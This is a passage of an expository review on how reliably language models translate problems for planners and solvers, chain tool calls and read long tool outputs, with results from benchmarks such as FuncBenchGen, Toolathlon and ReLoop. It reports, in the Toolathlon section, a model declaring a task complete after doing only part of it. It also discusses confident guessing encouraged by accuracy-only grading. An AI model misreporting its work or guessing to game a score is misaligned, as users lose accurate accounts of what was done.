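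The amount to copy can also grow faster than the number of people or places. A sample from Meeting Planning has three friends in three districts and a starting point in a fourth. It lists 12 travel times, one for each direction between each pair of districts, and the times for the two directions differ by one to three minutes. Ten friends in ten different districts, with the starting point in an eleventh, would require 110 travel times.

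A formalizer can also copy every detail correctly and still miss an unstated rule. A sample from Trip Planning asks for a seven-day trip with 4 days in Madrid, 3 in Dublin and 2 in Tallinn, including a workshop in Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The stays add up to nine days. The trip is possible only because a day with a flight counts for both cities, which the problem never states. The traveller is therefore in Madrid on days 1–4, in Dublin on days 4–6 and in Tallinn on days 6–7. A model that works out the trip in text may reinterpret the question when the days don't add up. A formalizer has to get the rule right before anything is solved, and a program that puts the traveller in one city per day finds no trip. This may be one reason formalizers consistently did worse than unaided reasoning on Trip Planning.

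### Copying a hundred blocks

Formalizers remained much more accurate on BlocksWorld. Jiang and colleagues tested problems with 5 to 100 blocks, described in lists of statements such as "block 8 is on top of block 35". Gemini 3 Flash, used as a formalizer, stayed at 100% accuracy up to 100 blocks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also highly accurate, but an older model fell to 30%.

The models received the domain file and had to write only the problem file. Because the planner often crashed on such large problems, the researchers compared the objects, starting facts and goals with those in a reference file and counted any difference as a failure. Their scores therefore measure whether the input was faithful, which is only one factor in the chance of a correct answer. A matching file counted as a success even if the planner couldn't solve it, and a file with a harmless extra goal fact counted as a failure.

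If errors are independent, an accuracy of 30% on files with 279 facts corresponds to an error in about one fact in 230. Even this low error rate leaves most files with a mistake. One of the study's prompts has the model review its draft and lists possible mistakes. The draft may keep most of a large arrangement but change a few blocks at the bottom or top of a stack, or it may replace a long stack with a simpler numerical or repeating pattern. A model that continues text by likelihood could easily make the second mistake, because a regular sequence is often the likely continuation.

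The older model recovered to 100% when it translated the description piece by piece. One prompt was only for the header of the file, which names the problem, the domain and all the objects. Another was for the facts, which the model translated one statement at a time. For "block 8 is on top of block 35", it only had to write `(on block8 block35)`. This prompt included an instruction not to write the two section headings, since they should appear only once in the finished file.

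Errors still compound with this method, but each one becomes much less likely. Because the model has only one statement to translate per request, it can't lose its place in the list, skip a line or continue a pattern from the lines before. The method needs many more requests, roughly 280 for the example with 100 blocks if each request covers one fact.

Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, reasoning that every result was either 0% or 100%. The 30% result is an exception, so its exact value is somewhat uncertain, but the rise from 30% to 100% is large enough to take seriously.

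Because the researchers generated these descriptions from a template, a short conventional program could also turn each statement back into a fact, which would be simpler than using a language model. The same is true of many real lists, such as an export from a stock system. The experiment is still a useful test of how accurately a model can copy, which matters when the data is in a user's message and no one has written a program to read it.

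### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the models are part of the explanation. The newest model in the study of schedules and trips was GPT-5, which is older than Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Amonkar's later study used newer models, but accuracy still fell on the larger problems in Meeting Planning and ZebraLogic. The declines were smaller than in the earlier study, though the two studies divided the problems differently. Better models seem to have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

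The task probably matters more. In BlocksWorld, a hundredth block adds a few more statements of a kind the model has already translated many times. The domain file fixed the vocabulary and rules, and the prompt for large problems also stated that every block must rest on exactly one thing. In the scheduling problems, the model had to choose the unknowns, decide how to represent time and turn each sentence into a logical condition. With plain Python, it also had to write the search. The prompts showed only the answer format, not an example of a finished program.

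If ten more constraints cut accuracy in half, the model would have to get each one wrong about 7% of the time, because 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.48. Yet Gemini 3 Flash wrote files with hundreds of facts without a mistake. Ten constraints is only an illustrative number, and harder problems may differ in other ways, but a difference in copying skill alone could hardly produce such a gap in error rates.

The scores also measure different things. The scheduling study ran the programs and checked the final plans, so it counted search failures as well as translation failures. But this can't explain much of the gap, because the researchers traced most errors of meaning to wrongly stated constraints.

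The results suggest that current models can reliably copy hundreds of regular facts but are much less reliable when they have to interpret what they copy. To test this, researchers could give one model the same schedules both in ordinary prose and as a list of ready-made constraints. If accuracy fell only on the prose versions as the schedules grew, interpretation would be the cause.

### Short descriptions of large instances

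Jiang and colleagues themselves argue that BlocksWorld makes formalizers look better than they are. In standard benchmarks, each statement in the description corresponds to one fact in the file, but people rarely describe large problems that way. They might say that every warehouse has a road to every other warehouse instead of listing each road. The researchers call these "unraveling" problems because a short description expands into a very large file.

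In the paper's version of BlocksWorld, two sentences describe the starting position of 100 blocks. The odd-numbered blocks form one stack and the even-numbered blocks form another, with numbers increasing from top to bottom in both. Three other sets of problems use the same idea. In ChildSnack, a kitchen makes sandwiches and serves them to children at tables, with gluten-free ones for every third child. In Transport, trucks deliver packages between locations, and in OpenStacks, a factory makes products for orders that each include several products. The appendix also has an elevator problem, with a formula for the cost of travelling between any two floors.

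The table shows how many starting facts these files need, calculated from the paper's examples. The other quantities, such as the number of trucks, stay the same.

| Problem | What grows | Starting facts at size 10 | Starting facts at size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld, two stacks | blocks | 13 | 103 |
| ChildSnack | children | 61 | 571 |
| Elevators | floors | 210 | 15,285 |
| Transport | locations | 201 | 19,821 |

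The last two grow with the square of the size. Transport needs a road and a length for every ordered pair of locations, so 100 locations need 9,900 of each. The description still needs only one sentence to connect every location to every other, and a few words to give each road a length of 1. Translating sentence by sentence doesn't help here, because one sentence stands for thousands of facts.

Formalizers that wrote such files directly lost accuracy as the problems grew. Jiang and colleagues therefore asked the models for a Python program that generates the file, an approach they call higher-order formalization. For the two stacks of blocks, the part that writes the starting facts can be as short as this:

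```
n = 100
for i in range(1, n + 1):
    if i + 2 <= n:
        print(f"(on block{i} block{i+2})")
    else:
        print(f"(on-table block{i})")
print("(clear block1) (clear block2) (arm-empty)")
```

The program puts block 1 on block 3, block 2 on block 4 and so on, and leaves blocks 99 and 100 on the table. It prints all 103 facts, and changing the 100 to 1,000 makes it print 1,003. The interpreter now does the repetitive writing, as the planner does the search, so the model doesn't have to write out the parts that grow with the problem. The placeholders that hid the values in a schedule had the same effect.

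Generator programs improved results on large problems, especially those with very compressed descriptions. The evidence from BlocksWorld is weaker than it looks, because the sample program in the prompt already builds one stack of odd-numbered blocks and one of even-numbered blocks, in the order the task requires. The model could copy that code for the starting position and change only the number of blocks. It still had to copy the goal into the program one position at a time, because the goal was a long list of unrelated positions. ChildSnack is a fairer test, because its prompt used the same sample program, which comes from a different kind of problem.

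### When the generator is wrong

A generator program avoids copying errors but can encode the rule incorrectly. Jiang and colleagues examined up to ten errors each from ChildSnack, Transport and OpenStacks, all in programs written by an older Qwen model. In ChildSnack, all the errors were in the loop that assigns children to places. In OpenStacks, 90% were in loops, mostly the one that decides which products belong to which order. In Transport, half were in the declarations of object types and half in the loops that place packages or set truck capacities.

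One of the OpenStacks programs shifted every order by two products. With the twelve products used in the study, the first order should have included products 5, 6 and 7, but the program gave it 7, 8 and 9. Each of the other orders also had one correct product and two wrong ones. This single wrong number made every order wrong, however many there were, whereas a model that copies facts one by one might make a few scattered mistakes. But the single error is easier to find and correct, and a person who checked the first order by hand would have noticed it.

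An error in ChildSnack would be harder to spot. The correct program for 30 children put children 2–11 at the first table, 12–21 at the second, and 22–30 and child 1 at the third. The Qwen model's program divided the children into consecutive groups. If each group had ten children, only children 1, 11 and 21 were at the wrong table. Checking child 1 would have exposed the mistake, but checking children 2–10 would not.

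Even the researchers may have made a mistake with a rule of this kind. Their sample description gives gluten-free sandwiches to every third child starting from child 1, and their sample file marks children 1 and 4. But the program they print as correct marks children whose numbers are divisible by three, such as 3 and 6. That program is wrong unless it belongs to a problem with different wording.

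Prompting the Qwen model a second time to review the repeating patterns in its program improved its results on all three problem sets. Some of the gain may come from hints about known mistakes. For example, the review prompt for ChildSnack included a warning not to shift a recurring group that begins with a particular member. A user with a new problem wouldn't know which warnings to include.

### A thousand children

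Generator programs have the greatest advantage on very large instances. A ChildSnack file for 1,000 children, a size that Jiang and colleagues also consider, needs 5,671 starting facts, 1,000 goal facts and the names of about 4,000 objects. Writing that file out directly would probably take around 80,000 tokens, while the generator program is no longer than it is for 20 children.

At this size, the planner can crash or time out even if the translation is perfect. To make a sandwich, it can combine any portion of bread with any filling and give the result any unused sandwich name. Many planners list all these combinations before they start to search. There are 27,000 (30³) for 30 children and a billion (1,000³) for 1,000.

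Most of these combinations are interchangeable, because it makes no difference which ordinary slice of bread goes to which child. A better description would give the number of portions instead of naming each one. The model would then have to write a new domain file instead of filling in the facts for an existing one, and the researchers tested only fixed domain files.

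## Long chains of calls, large tool sets and long results

One call to a planner can answer a question about a hundred blocks, but other tasks take several calls, where one call uses the result of another. To book a taxi for an hour after a sightseeing tour, a model has to look up the hotel's location, use it to find nearby tours, pick one on the right day and pass its end time to the taxi service. Even if every program works perfectly, the model still has to pass the values between them. It may also have to pick the right tools out of dozens and find one value in thousands of lines of output.

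### Functions that feed other functions

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) describes FuncBenchGen, a program that generates artificial tasks of this kind. Each function has a meaningless name such as func_yep, takes one or more numbers and returns a three-digit number. The model receives a list of functions, some starting values and a target value to find. Every input and output has a type and a subtype, and one function's output can serve as another's input if their types and subtypes match. The dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, so no function depends on its own output, even indirectly. The model does not receive this graph and has to infer it from the types and subtypes.

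Because the values are random, the model can't calculate them in text. If any input to a function is wrong, the function returns a random number instead of the correct value and gives no error message, so one early mistake can make every later result wrong.

The researchers varied the number of functions a task needed and added as many as 40 that it didn't need. They stopped a model once it had made twice the necessary number of calls.

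| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

These models are now more than a year old. GPT-5's results roughly fit the formula for compounding errors, which would give success rates of 62%, 39% and 15% if the error rate were 9% per necessary call.

But some calls are much harder than others. The researchers also varied the depth of the graph, the length of its longest chain of dependencies. On tasks with ten functions, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time at depth 1, where nine functions use only starting values and the tenth combines their results. At depths 4 to 8, it succeeded less than 30% of the time. All of these tasks need ten calls, so the number of calls can't explain the difference. The error rate works out to about 1% per call at depth 1 and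 more than 11% at depths 4 to 8. GPT-5 did slightly better again when the ten functions formed a single line, perhaps because each function then needs only the result of the one before it.

The test software logged every call and classified the faulty ones. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent function or supplied the wrong number of inputs. In 80% of its faulty calls, it filled in a value it had not yet obtained. In the other 20%, it had already obtained the right value but used a different one. In one example, GPT-5 got the right value from its fifth call but used an irrelevant function's output instead in its ninth. These are percentages of faulty calls, not of tasks, so one skipped function may account for several faulty calls.

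As a simple remedy, Maekawa and colleagues had each function return a list of all the values found so far along with its own result. The list added no new information and even included wrong values from earlier faulty calls. GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five functions still rose from 62.5% to 81.3% (from 50 to 65 of 80 tasks), while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. GPT-5 had apparently been failing to use values already in its text. The researchers tested the list only on these short tasks.

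If the model could write one program instead of making separate calls, the interpreter would store each result under a name and pass it on exactly. If the program used a name before assigning it a value, the interpreter would stop with an error message, so the most common silent error in this experiment would become visible. The model would still have to work out which function's output each function needs, and a program that used the wrong stored value would still run without an error message.

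### Many similar tools

FuncBenchGen includes two kinds of irrelevant functions. Some accept outputs from the functions that the task needs, while others have incompatible types. The first kind lowered success rates for most models. The second had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than with no irrelevant functions, but GPT-5 did better. A long list of tools therefore seems to do less harm than a few tools that look relevant. The amount of reasoning also matters, since GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded on fewer than 20% of five-function tasks whenever there were irrelevant functions.

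In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the worked solutions of competition mathematics problems into about 12,000 small Python tools with meaningful names and descriptions. For each problem, a model received the tools from the problem's worked solution, those tools plus five distractors from the same area of mathematics, or five distractors alone. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the share of problems on which the model called at least one tool.

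| Model | Correct tools | Correct tools and distractors | Distractors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% (66%) | 97.8% (68%) | 97.8% (15%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% (5%) | 99.0% (19%) | 98.9% (18%) |
| GPT-5 | 99.2% (4%) | 99.2% (5%) | 99.0% (0.3%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% (86%) | 55.3% (86%) | 49.8% (67%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% (89%) | 60.6% (76%) | 56.3% (69%) |

GPT-5's scores show little about how well it chooses tools, because it solved almost every problem in text. Claude 4.6 called tools much more often, so its results are more informative. On the problems where it made a call, its accuracy was 97.9% with the correct tools alone and 96.5% with distractors added. When it had only distractors, it mostly solved the problems itself without calling them. The small model Llama 3 8B, by contrast, called distractors on 93% of problems and got 8% right.

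The figures for the older models are not entirely consistent. With distractors only, the paper gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy as 40.8% with a call, 39.7% without one and 49.8% overall, but the overall figure should lie between the other two. Small differences between these models are therefore unreliable.

Choi and colleagues also tried up to 50 distractors, at five levels of similarity to the correct tools. With the correct tools alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on three-step problems and 60% on six-step problems. With 50 of the most similar distractors added, it scored 82% and 59%. Some of these distractors may have been usable substitutes, since two tools with similar descriptions can do the same job. The researchers conclude that similar distractors do the most harm on problems with many steps, but the evidence for the longest problems is limited. All of GPT-4o-mini's scores on problems with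 eight or more steps are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven problems.

The three older models also became less accurate as they made longer chains of calls, and Llama 3 8B declined most steeply. Part of this decline may come from the problems themselves, because models tend to make more calls on hard problems and after failed attempts. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 stayed accurate at every chain length they produced. But GPT-5 produced only short chains, and Choi and colleagues caution that its results don't show it could manage long ones.

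GPT-5 completed only 15% of the tasks with twenty functions in FuncBenchGen, where it could not avoid the calls. It would probably do better on real chains of the same length, because FuncBenchGen's meaningless function names removed clues that real tool descriptions provide.

### Long results

Even when a tool returns the right data, a model may fail to find the answer in it. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) collected real responses from web services, including hotel searches, aircraft seat maps and company filings. The responses are in JSON, a text format with nested, labelled fields. To test the effect of length, the researchers merged records into responses of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Over this range, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral-large's by 91%.

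In responses of 80,000 tokens, the models were also more accurate when the relevant record came near the end. Accuracy varied with position by 5% for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral-large. These are old models, but the difference between them is a good reason to test long responses on the model that will process them.

The researchers also compared two ways for the model to answer questions about a response. It either read the response and answered in text, or wrote a Python program to extract the answer. Suppose a search returns 400 hotels and the user asks how many cost less than 100 dollars. In text, the model has to check 400 prices and keep count, but a program can do this in one line. If the software keeps the list in a file, only the count has to enter the model's context. The model then doesn't have to reprocess the list every time it continues, and its context is shorter when it makes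 later calls.

On questions that required filtering or combining records, all 15 models were more accurate with code than by reading. Switching GPT-4o from reading to code changed 40% of its answers to questions that required combining records from wrong to right, and 2% from right to wrong. But when the question only required looking up a single value, 10 of the 15 models did better by reading, and switching GPT-4o to code changed 1% of its answers from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong.

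A program can fail on a simple lookup if the model writes it for the wrong data format. In some of the responses, prices were text beginning with "USD" rather than numbers. A program that sorted this text to find the cheapest room would put "USD 100" before "USD 95", because 1 comes before 9, and return the wrong room without an error message.

The model wrote the most accurate programs when its input included the full response, less accurate ones when it included a shortened version, and the least accurate when it included only a description of the fields. In the most accurate set-up, code did the counting, but the model still had to process the whole response once. Using a shortened version lowers accuracy somewhat but requires far less text, and it may be the only option when the full response is too long for the model.

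### Using or rejecting the result

A short, correct result doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents (models that act over several rounds) that each know only part of a problem. In one task, three agents divide up ten jobs. The jobs use private resources, such as an agent's time, and shared ones, such as a budget. Each agent sees its own private resources and a fragment of every shared resource, and the fragments add up to the true amount. The agents exchange messages for up to six rounds, and a leader makes the final decision.

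In one version of the task, a solver calculates the best plan from an agent's current estimate of the resources, and the plan appears in the agent's prompt. A plan's score is its value as a percentage of the best possible value, or zero if the plan exceeds a limit.

| Model | Score of the solver's plan | Score of the final decision | Final decision identical to the solver's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
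| GPT-5.1 | 96.7 | 76.1 | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.1 | 64.4 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58.6 | 52.5 | 22% |

The solver's plans would score 100 if the estimates were correct, so any shortfall in the first column comes from wrong inputs. The further drop in the second column comes from what the agents did with the plan. Qwen3-Next-80B lost most of its points through wrong inputs, because the solver found the best plan for resources the group didn't have.

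GPT-5.1 had the opposite problem. Its average of 96.7 is what 58 perfect plans and two invalid ones would give over the 60 tasks, yet its final decision never matched the solver's plan. It scored 80.3 without the solver, so access to almost perfect plans didn't improve its decisions.

In individual cases, Wang and colleagues found that agents tended to calculate their own plan instead of adopting the solver's. In one case, each of the three agents saw only part of the ingredients (63, 74 and 204 units, or 341 in total). Two of them mistook their own share for the total and objected that the solver's plan used too much. The leader went along with them, and the group failed to agree on a valid plan. Without a solver, the group agreed on a small but valid plan for the same task.

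The set-up may have encouraged this. The prompt told agents to challenge proposals that looked infeasible, and the researchers switched off the models' internal thinking. GPT-5.1 used the solver well in other conditions. When every agent could see all the information, it scored 99.1 with the solver. In a simpler task, where two agents chose a menu from limited ingredients, its final menu matched the solver's 86% of the time. So it probably rejected good plans because they conflicted with its partial information about the resources, not because it tends to reject solvers' plans.

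Older models often made the reverse mistake and accepted results that were plainly wrong. Sun, Min and colleagues (*Tools Fail*, 2024) gave five models 300 short equations, each with a falsified calculator result. For (2 + 3) × 5, the result might be 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. A model's accuracy was up to 47 percentage points lower with the false results than without a calculator.

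When the models reasoned step by step, warning them that the tool could make mistakes raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. But these equations were easy enough for the models to solve in text. A model could notice a wrong sign in the product of two twenty-digit numbers, but it would have little chance of spotting a wrong digit in the middle.

A surprising result from a working exact algorithm is more likely to come from a wrong input than from a wrong calculation. In the ingredients example, an agent could have checked the input by adding up the three amounts and comparing the sum with the total in the call. That takes two additions, whereas working out a new plan in text means redoing the part of the task that the solver does best.

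### Tool errors in realistic tasks

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark that combines long chains of calls, many tools and long results. Its 108 tasks span 32 applications, including email, spreadsheets, databases and online shops. In one task, the model downloads students' programs from email attachments, runs them and enters grades in a course system. The model has about 70 tools per task on average and takes around 20 rounds of calls. A script then checks whether the applications are in the correct state. Many of the tools look up or change data instead of computing an exact result, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how reliably models call exact algorithms.

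All the models made calls that returned error messages, but the models with more errors were not consistently less successful. This may be because a model can learn how a tool works from the error messages. Within most models, however, runs with errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. Hard tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures.

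Counting error messages also misses failures that produce none. In one run, Claude 4 Sonnet had to record developers' tasks from a large software project in a table, but it entered only 91 of 116 rows. In another, Grok Code Fast 1 had to analyse music charts for every year of the 1940s. After 66 rounds it had finished only 1940. It then suggested that the user repeat the steps for the other years and declared the task complete.

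Between 15% and 35% of runs, depending on the model, included a tool output too long to show in full. The software cut these outputs off at 100,000 characters and gave the model tools for searching the rest. Most models succeeded less often in these runs, even though the tasks often required only simple work such as comparing prices.

The number of rounds predicted difficulty less well. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into thirds by the average number of rounds each took. Models did best on the shortest third, but the middle and longest thirds were about equally hard. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better on the longest third than on the middle one. A fixed chance of failure per call would not produce this pattern. The researchers suspect that models often stop before they have looked at enough of the available information.

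Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the best model in October 2025, with an average success rate of 38.6%. Over three runs, it completed 51.9% of the tasks at least once but only 20.4% all three times. Its results varied between runs on about 34 of the 108 tasks.

Scores have since risen considerably. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 61.7% on Toolathlon, according to Agentpedia. On MCP Atlas, which has 1,000 tasks involving 36 real tool servers, CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* (2026) lists 83.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models' developers used different test software, so this small gap doesn't show which model is better. Scores on AutomationBench, which Anthropic lists among its tests of professional work, are much lower but rising quickly. Data Science Dojo reports 17.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 31.4% for its successor, Fable 5.1.

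Models still vary from run to run on similar tests. On CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 averages 68% on single runs and Claude Opus 4.6 67%. If a task counts only when all three runs succeed, GPT-5.2 drops to 53% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 58%.

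## Why accuracy can rise while error rates stay high

Developers usually report progress as a rise in accuracy. Wrong answers often become rarer as accuracy rises, but not always. A model may start giving wrong answers to problems it used to leave unanswered, or improve on average while still failing on some small inputs. Its users may also send it harder problems than before.

### Wrong answers in place of missing ones

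Accuracy, the wrong-answer rate and the no-answer rate add up to one, so

rise in wrong answers = fall in missing answers − rise in accuracy

If a change to the system removes more missing answers than it adds correct ones, wrong answers make up the difference.

Accuracy rose while error rates stayed high in the CP-SynC-XL experiments when Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt that asked for efficient programs. They report the share of instances with any properly formatted answer and the share with a correct one. The difference is the wrong-answer rate. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 in plain Python.

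| Prompt | Answer returned | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8% | 29.1% | 47.8 − 29.1 = 18.7% | 52.2% |
| Efficiency | 56.8% | 29.5% | 56.8 − 29.5 = 27.3% | 43.2% |

With the second prompt, missing answers fell by 9.0 percentage points, while correct answers rose by only 0.4 points and wrong answers rose by 8.6. The prompt was slightly more accurate, but it made wrong answers almost one and a half times as common. These are net changes, and some instances probably moved in the opposite direction.

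Incomplete searches are a likely cause. Under the efficiency prompt, DeepSeek switched to incomplete search in 23% of its Python programs. Such programs tend to return a result before the time limit whether or not they have found a solution.

The efficiency prompt raised accuracy in five of the study's nine combinations of model and programming method, and wrong answers also rose in four of those five. Most of these increases were below two points, so DeepSeek's result is an extreme case.

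More wrong answers can be acceptable if they come with many more correct ones. GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy was 18.0 points higher when it used OR-Tools from Python than when it used MiniZinc, and its wrong-answer rate was 4.1 points higher, so it gained more than four correct answers for each extra wrong one. DeepSeek's efficiency prompt, by contrast, produced more than twenty extra wrong answers for each extra correct one.

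### Programs that run but solve the wrong problem

Repairing crashes can also raise accuracy while error rates stay high, if most of the repaired programs are wrong. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures this on RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 inventory problems. A retailer has to decide how much of each product to order and when, at the lowest total cost, under interacting limits on storage, shelf life and supply. The language model writes a program for the solver Gurobi. The researchers record whether the solver finds a feasible solution, meaning one that satisfies the program's constraints, and whether its cost is within 0.01% of the reference.

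ReLoop, a method for improving these programs, begins with a prompt that asks the model to identify the parts of the problem, write out the mathematics, write the code and then compare the code with the description. If the program crashes or has no solution, the model receives the error and tries again. When constraints contradict each other, the error report lists the smallest set that conflicts. A further test checks for missing constraints and costs.

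| Model and method | Feasible solution | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, direct | 72.1% | 22.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, staged prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all of ReLoop | 100.0% | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct | 91.1% | 0.5% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, staged prompt | 53.2% | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all of ReLoop | 97.4% | 5.8% | 91.6% |

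Claude's accuracy rose by 8.5 points and its wrong-answer rate rose by 19.4 points. All of the accuracy gain came from the staged prompt. The later steps got the remaining programs to run, but every additional answer was wrong by this strict measure.

With DeepSeek, the staged prompt caused many crashes because the model wrote mathematical notation that it failed to turn into valid code. Accuracy rose and wrong answers fell by 41 points, since a crashed program gives no answer. The later steps then brought the share of feasible solutions back up by 44.2 points, of which 2.1 points were correct solutions.

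The strict tolerance explains few of these failures. Even if answers within 1% of the correct cost count as correct, Claude's accuracy with ReLoop is 35.3% and DeepSeek's is 11.1%.

A plan can be feasible but badly wrong if the program omits a line about initial stock. Suppose a shop sells milk that keeps for three weeks, and the program has separate variables for milk with one, two and three weeks left. Milk with three weeks left comes from new orders, but the program also has to state that the shop starts with no older milk. Without that line, the solver can add any amount of older milk for free, so it covers the first weeks' sales with milk the shop never bought. It then reports a very low cost and marks the plan as optimal. Models also commonly reverse the direction of substitution. In pilot tests, premium stock could serve customers who wanted the basic product, but four leading models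 got this backwards about 35% of the time.

The wrong-answer rates may be somewhat too high. In a sample prompt, a fixed formula divides each order among the distribution centres, while the reference formulation in the appendix lets each centre order separately. If the answer key differs from the prompts in the same way, a program that follows the prompt exactly can produce a higher cost than the reference when one centre runs out of storage. However, Lian and colleagues computed the reference costs from hand-written formulations, and Peran and colleagues rate the benchmark's answers as more reliable than those of competing benchmarks, for which they cite error rates of 15% to 54%.

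Accuracy can also overstate how often a model's programs are correct. Peran and colleagues describe an evaluation in which a model could reach the best possible value with only half of the required constraints. For example, if a warehouse is never full, a program without a storage limit finds the same plan as a correct one. That program can fail when demand grows and the limit begins to matter.

#### Which mistakes remain

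Wang and colleagues examined wrong answers in which the solver's answer satisfied the program's constraints but not the problem's. Twelve problems accounted for 90% of these cases in Python with OR-Tools. They read the programs for those twelve and found a mistranslation every time.

| Mistake | Share of the cases they read |
|---|---|
| Dropped one or two constraints from a long description | 38% |
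| Returned the variables in a form that the checker read differently | 36% |
| Recognized a familiar problem and wrote that one instead | 16% |
| Misread a special value, such as a zero or negative number | 10% |

The second row includes some cases where the instructions about output were ambiguous, so not all of these programs had misunderstood the task itself.

ReLoop's last test checks for missing constraints and costs. It makes a value in the data extreme, for example by cutting a storage limit to a thousandth of its original value, and solves the problem again. If the total cost changes by less than 5%, the program probably omits that limit, and the model tries to repair the program.

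The test helped more on MAMO-ComplexLP, a benchmark with shorter descriptions and constraints that interact less. It raised Claude's accuracy there from 75.4% to 79.8% while the share of feasible programs stayed at 98.0%, so wrong answers fell from 22.6% to 18.2%. On RetailOpt-190, Lian and colleagues attribute most remaining errors to programs that are internally consistent but organize the whole problem wrongly. The test can miss these errors because such a program still responds when the warehouse is made smaller.

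A later study, *ORSMT* (2026), found that the test misses most formulations that allow decisions the problem forbids. It ran the test on 1,905 outputs it had already shown to be wrong by comparing their meaning with the problem's. Of these, 1,114 allowed forbidden decisions, and 1,090 of those 1,114 passed.

### Grading that rewards guessing

A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer a missing answer to a wrong one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) attributes some of the false information that models state confidently to grading by accuracy alone. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a guess is right about once in 365 tries, while "I don't know" never earns a point. Over thousands of questions, the model that guesses gets the higher score.

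OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini answered a larger share of the questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, by 51 percentage points. Its accuracy was only 2 points higher, while its error rate was 49 points higher. Fidelity, the share of returned answers that are correct, is 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini.

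Even a small penalty for wrong answers reverses this ranking. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a missing answer earns nothing and a wrong answer costs k points. Then o4-mini scores higher only if

24 − 75k > 22 − 26k

which requires k to be less than 2/49, or about 0.04. A grader who thinks a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a correct one does good should therefore prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The same calculation for DeepSeek's two prompts gives a threshold of 0.4/8.6, or about 0.05.

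The penalty also determines when a model should answer. If it has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is more than zero only if

p > k/(1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a penalty of one point, the model should guess only if it is at least 50% confident, and with a penalty of nine points, only if it is at least 90% confident.

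OpenAI's comparison shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine a model's error rate, but it doesn't show that grading caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. SimpleQA also tests memory rather than computation, and the models answered without an external algorithm.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the argument to training. It examines four widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, and finds that none gives credit for declining to answer. Training that uses GSM8K often rewards only a matching number, so a model gets as little reward for admitting that it can't solve a problem as for making up a result. The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A blind guess at a twenty-digit product carries no penalty but is almost never right, so in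 exact computation the pressure to guess comes mainly from problems that a model can partly solve.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested one remedy, rewarding models during training for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward determined how much accuracy the models lost.

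No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A wrong timetable does little harm if the reader can check it in a minute, but an unnoticed error in a drug dose can be disastrous. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of OpenAI's argument, proposes stating the penalty in each test's instructions. A good model should then answer more freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high. Kalai and colleagues would add these instructions to existing benchmarks, because developers rarely feature separate tests of false statements on their main scoreboards.

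For a system that calls external algorithms, holding back would often mean reporting a timeout instead of returning an arbitrary result.

### The zero-error horizon

An average over many instances also does not show where the errors are. A user who relies on a model for small calculations needs to know whether it ever fails on them. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measures this with the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model solves every instance correctly. For multiplication, where size is the larger of the two numbers, a horizon of 20 means the model gets all 400 products from 1 × 1 to 20 × 20 right and makes at least one mistake when the larger number is 21.

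GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126 for multiplication, and it gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. When asked whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones, it was right on every string of up to four digits but wrong on 11000. The multiplication prompt told the model to give only the final number, so these results describe quick answers without written steps or tools.

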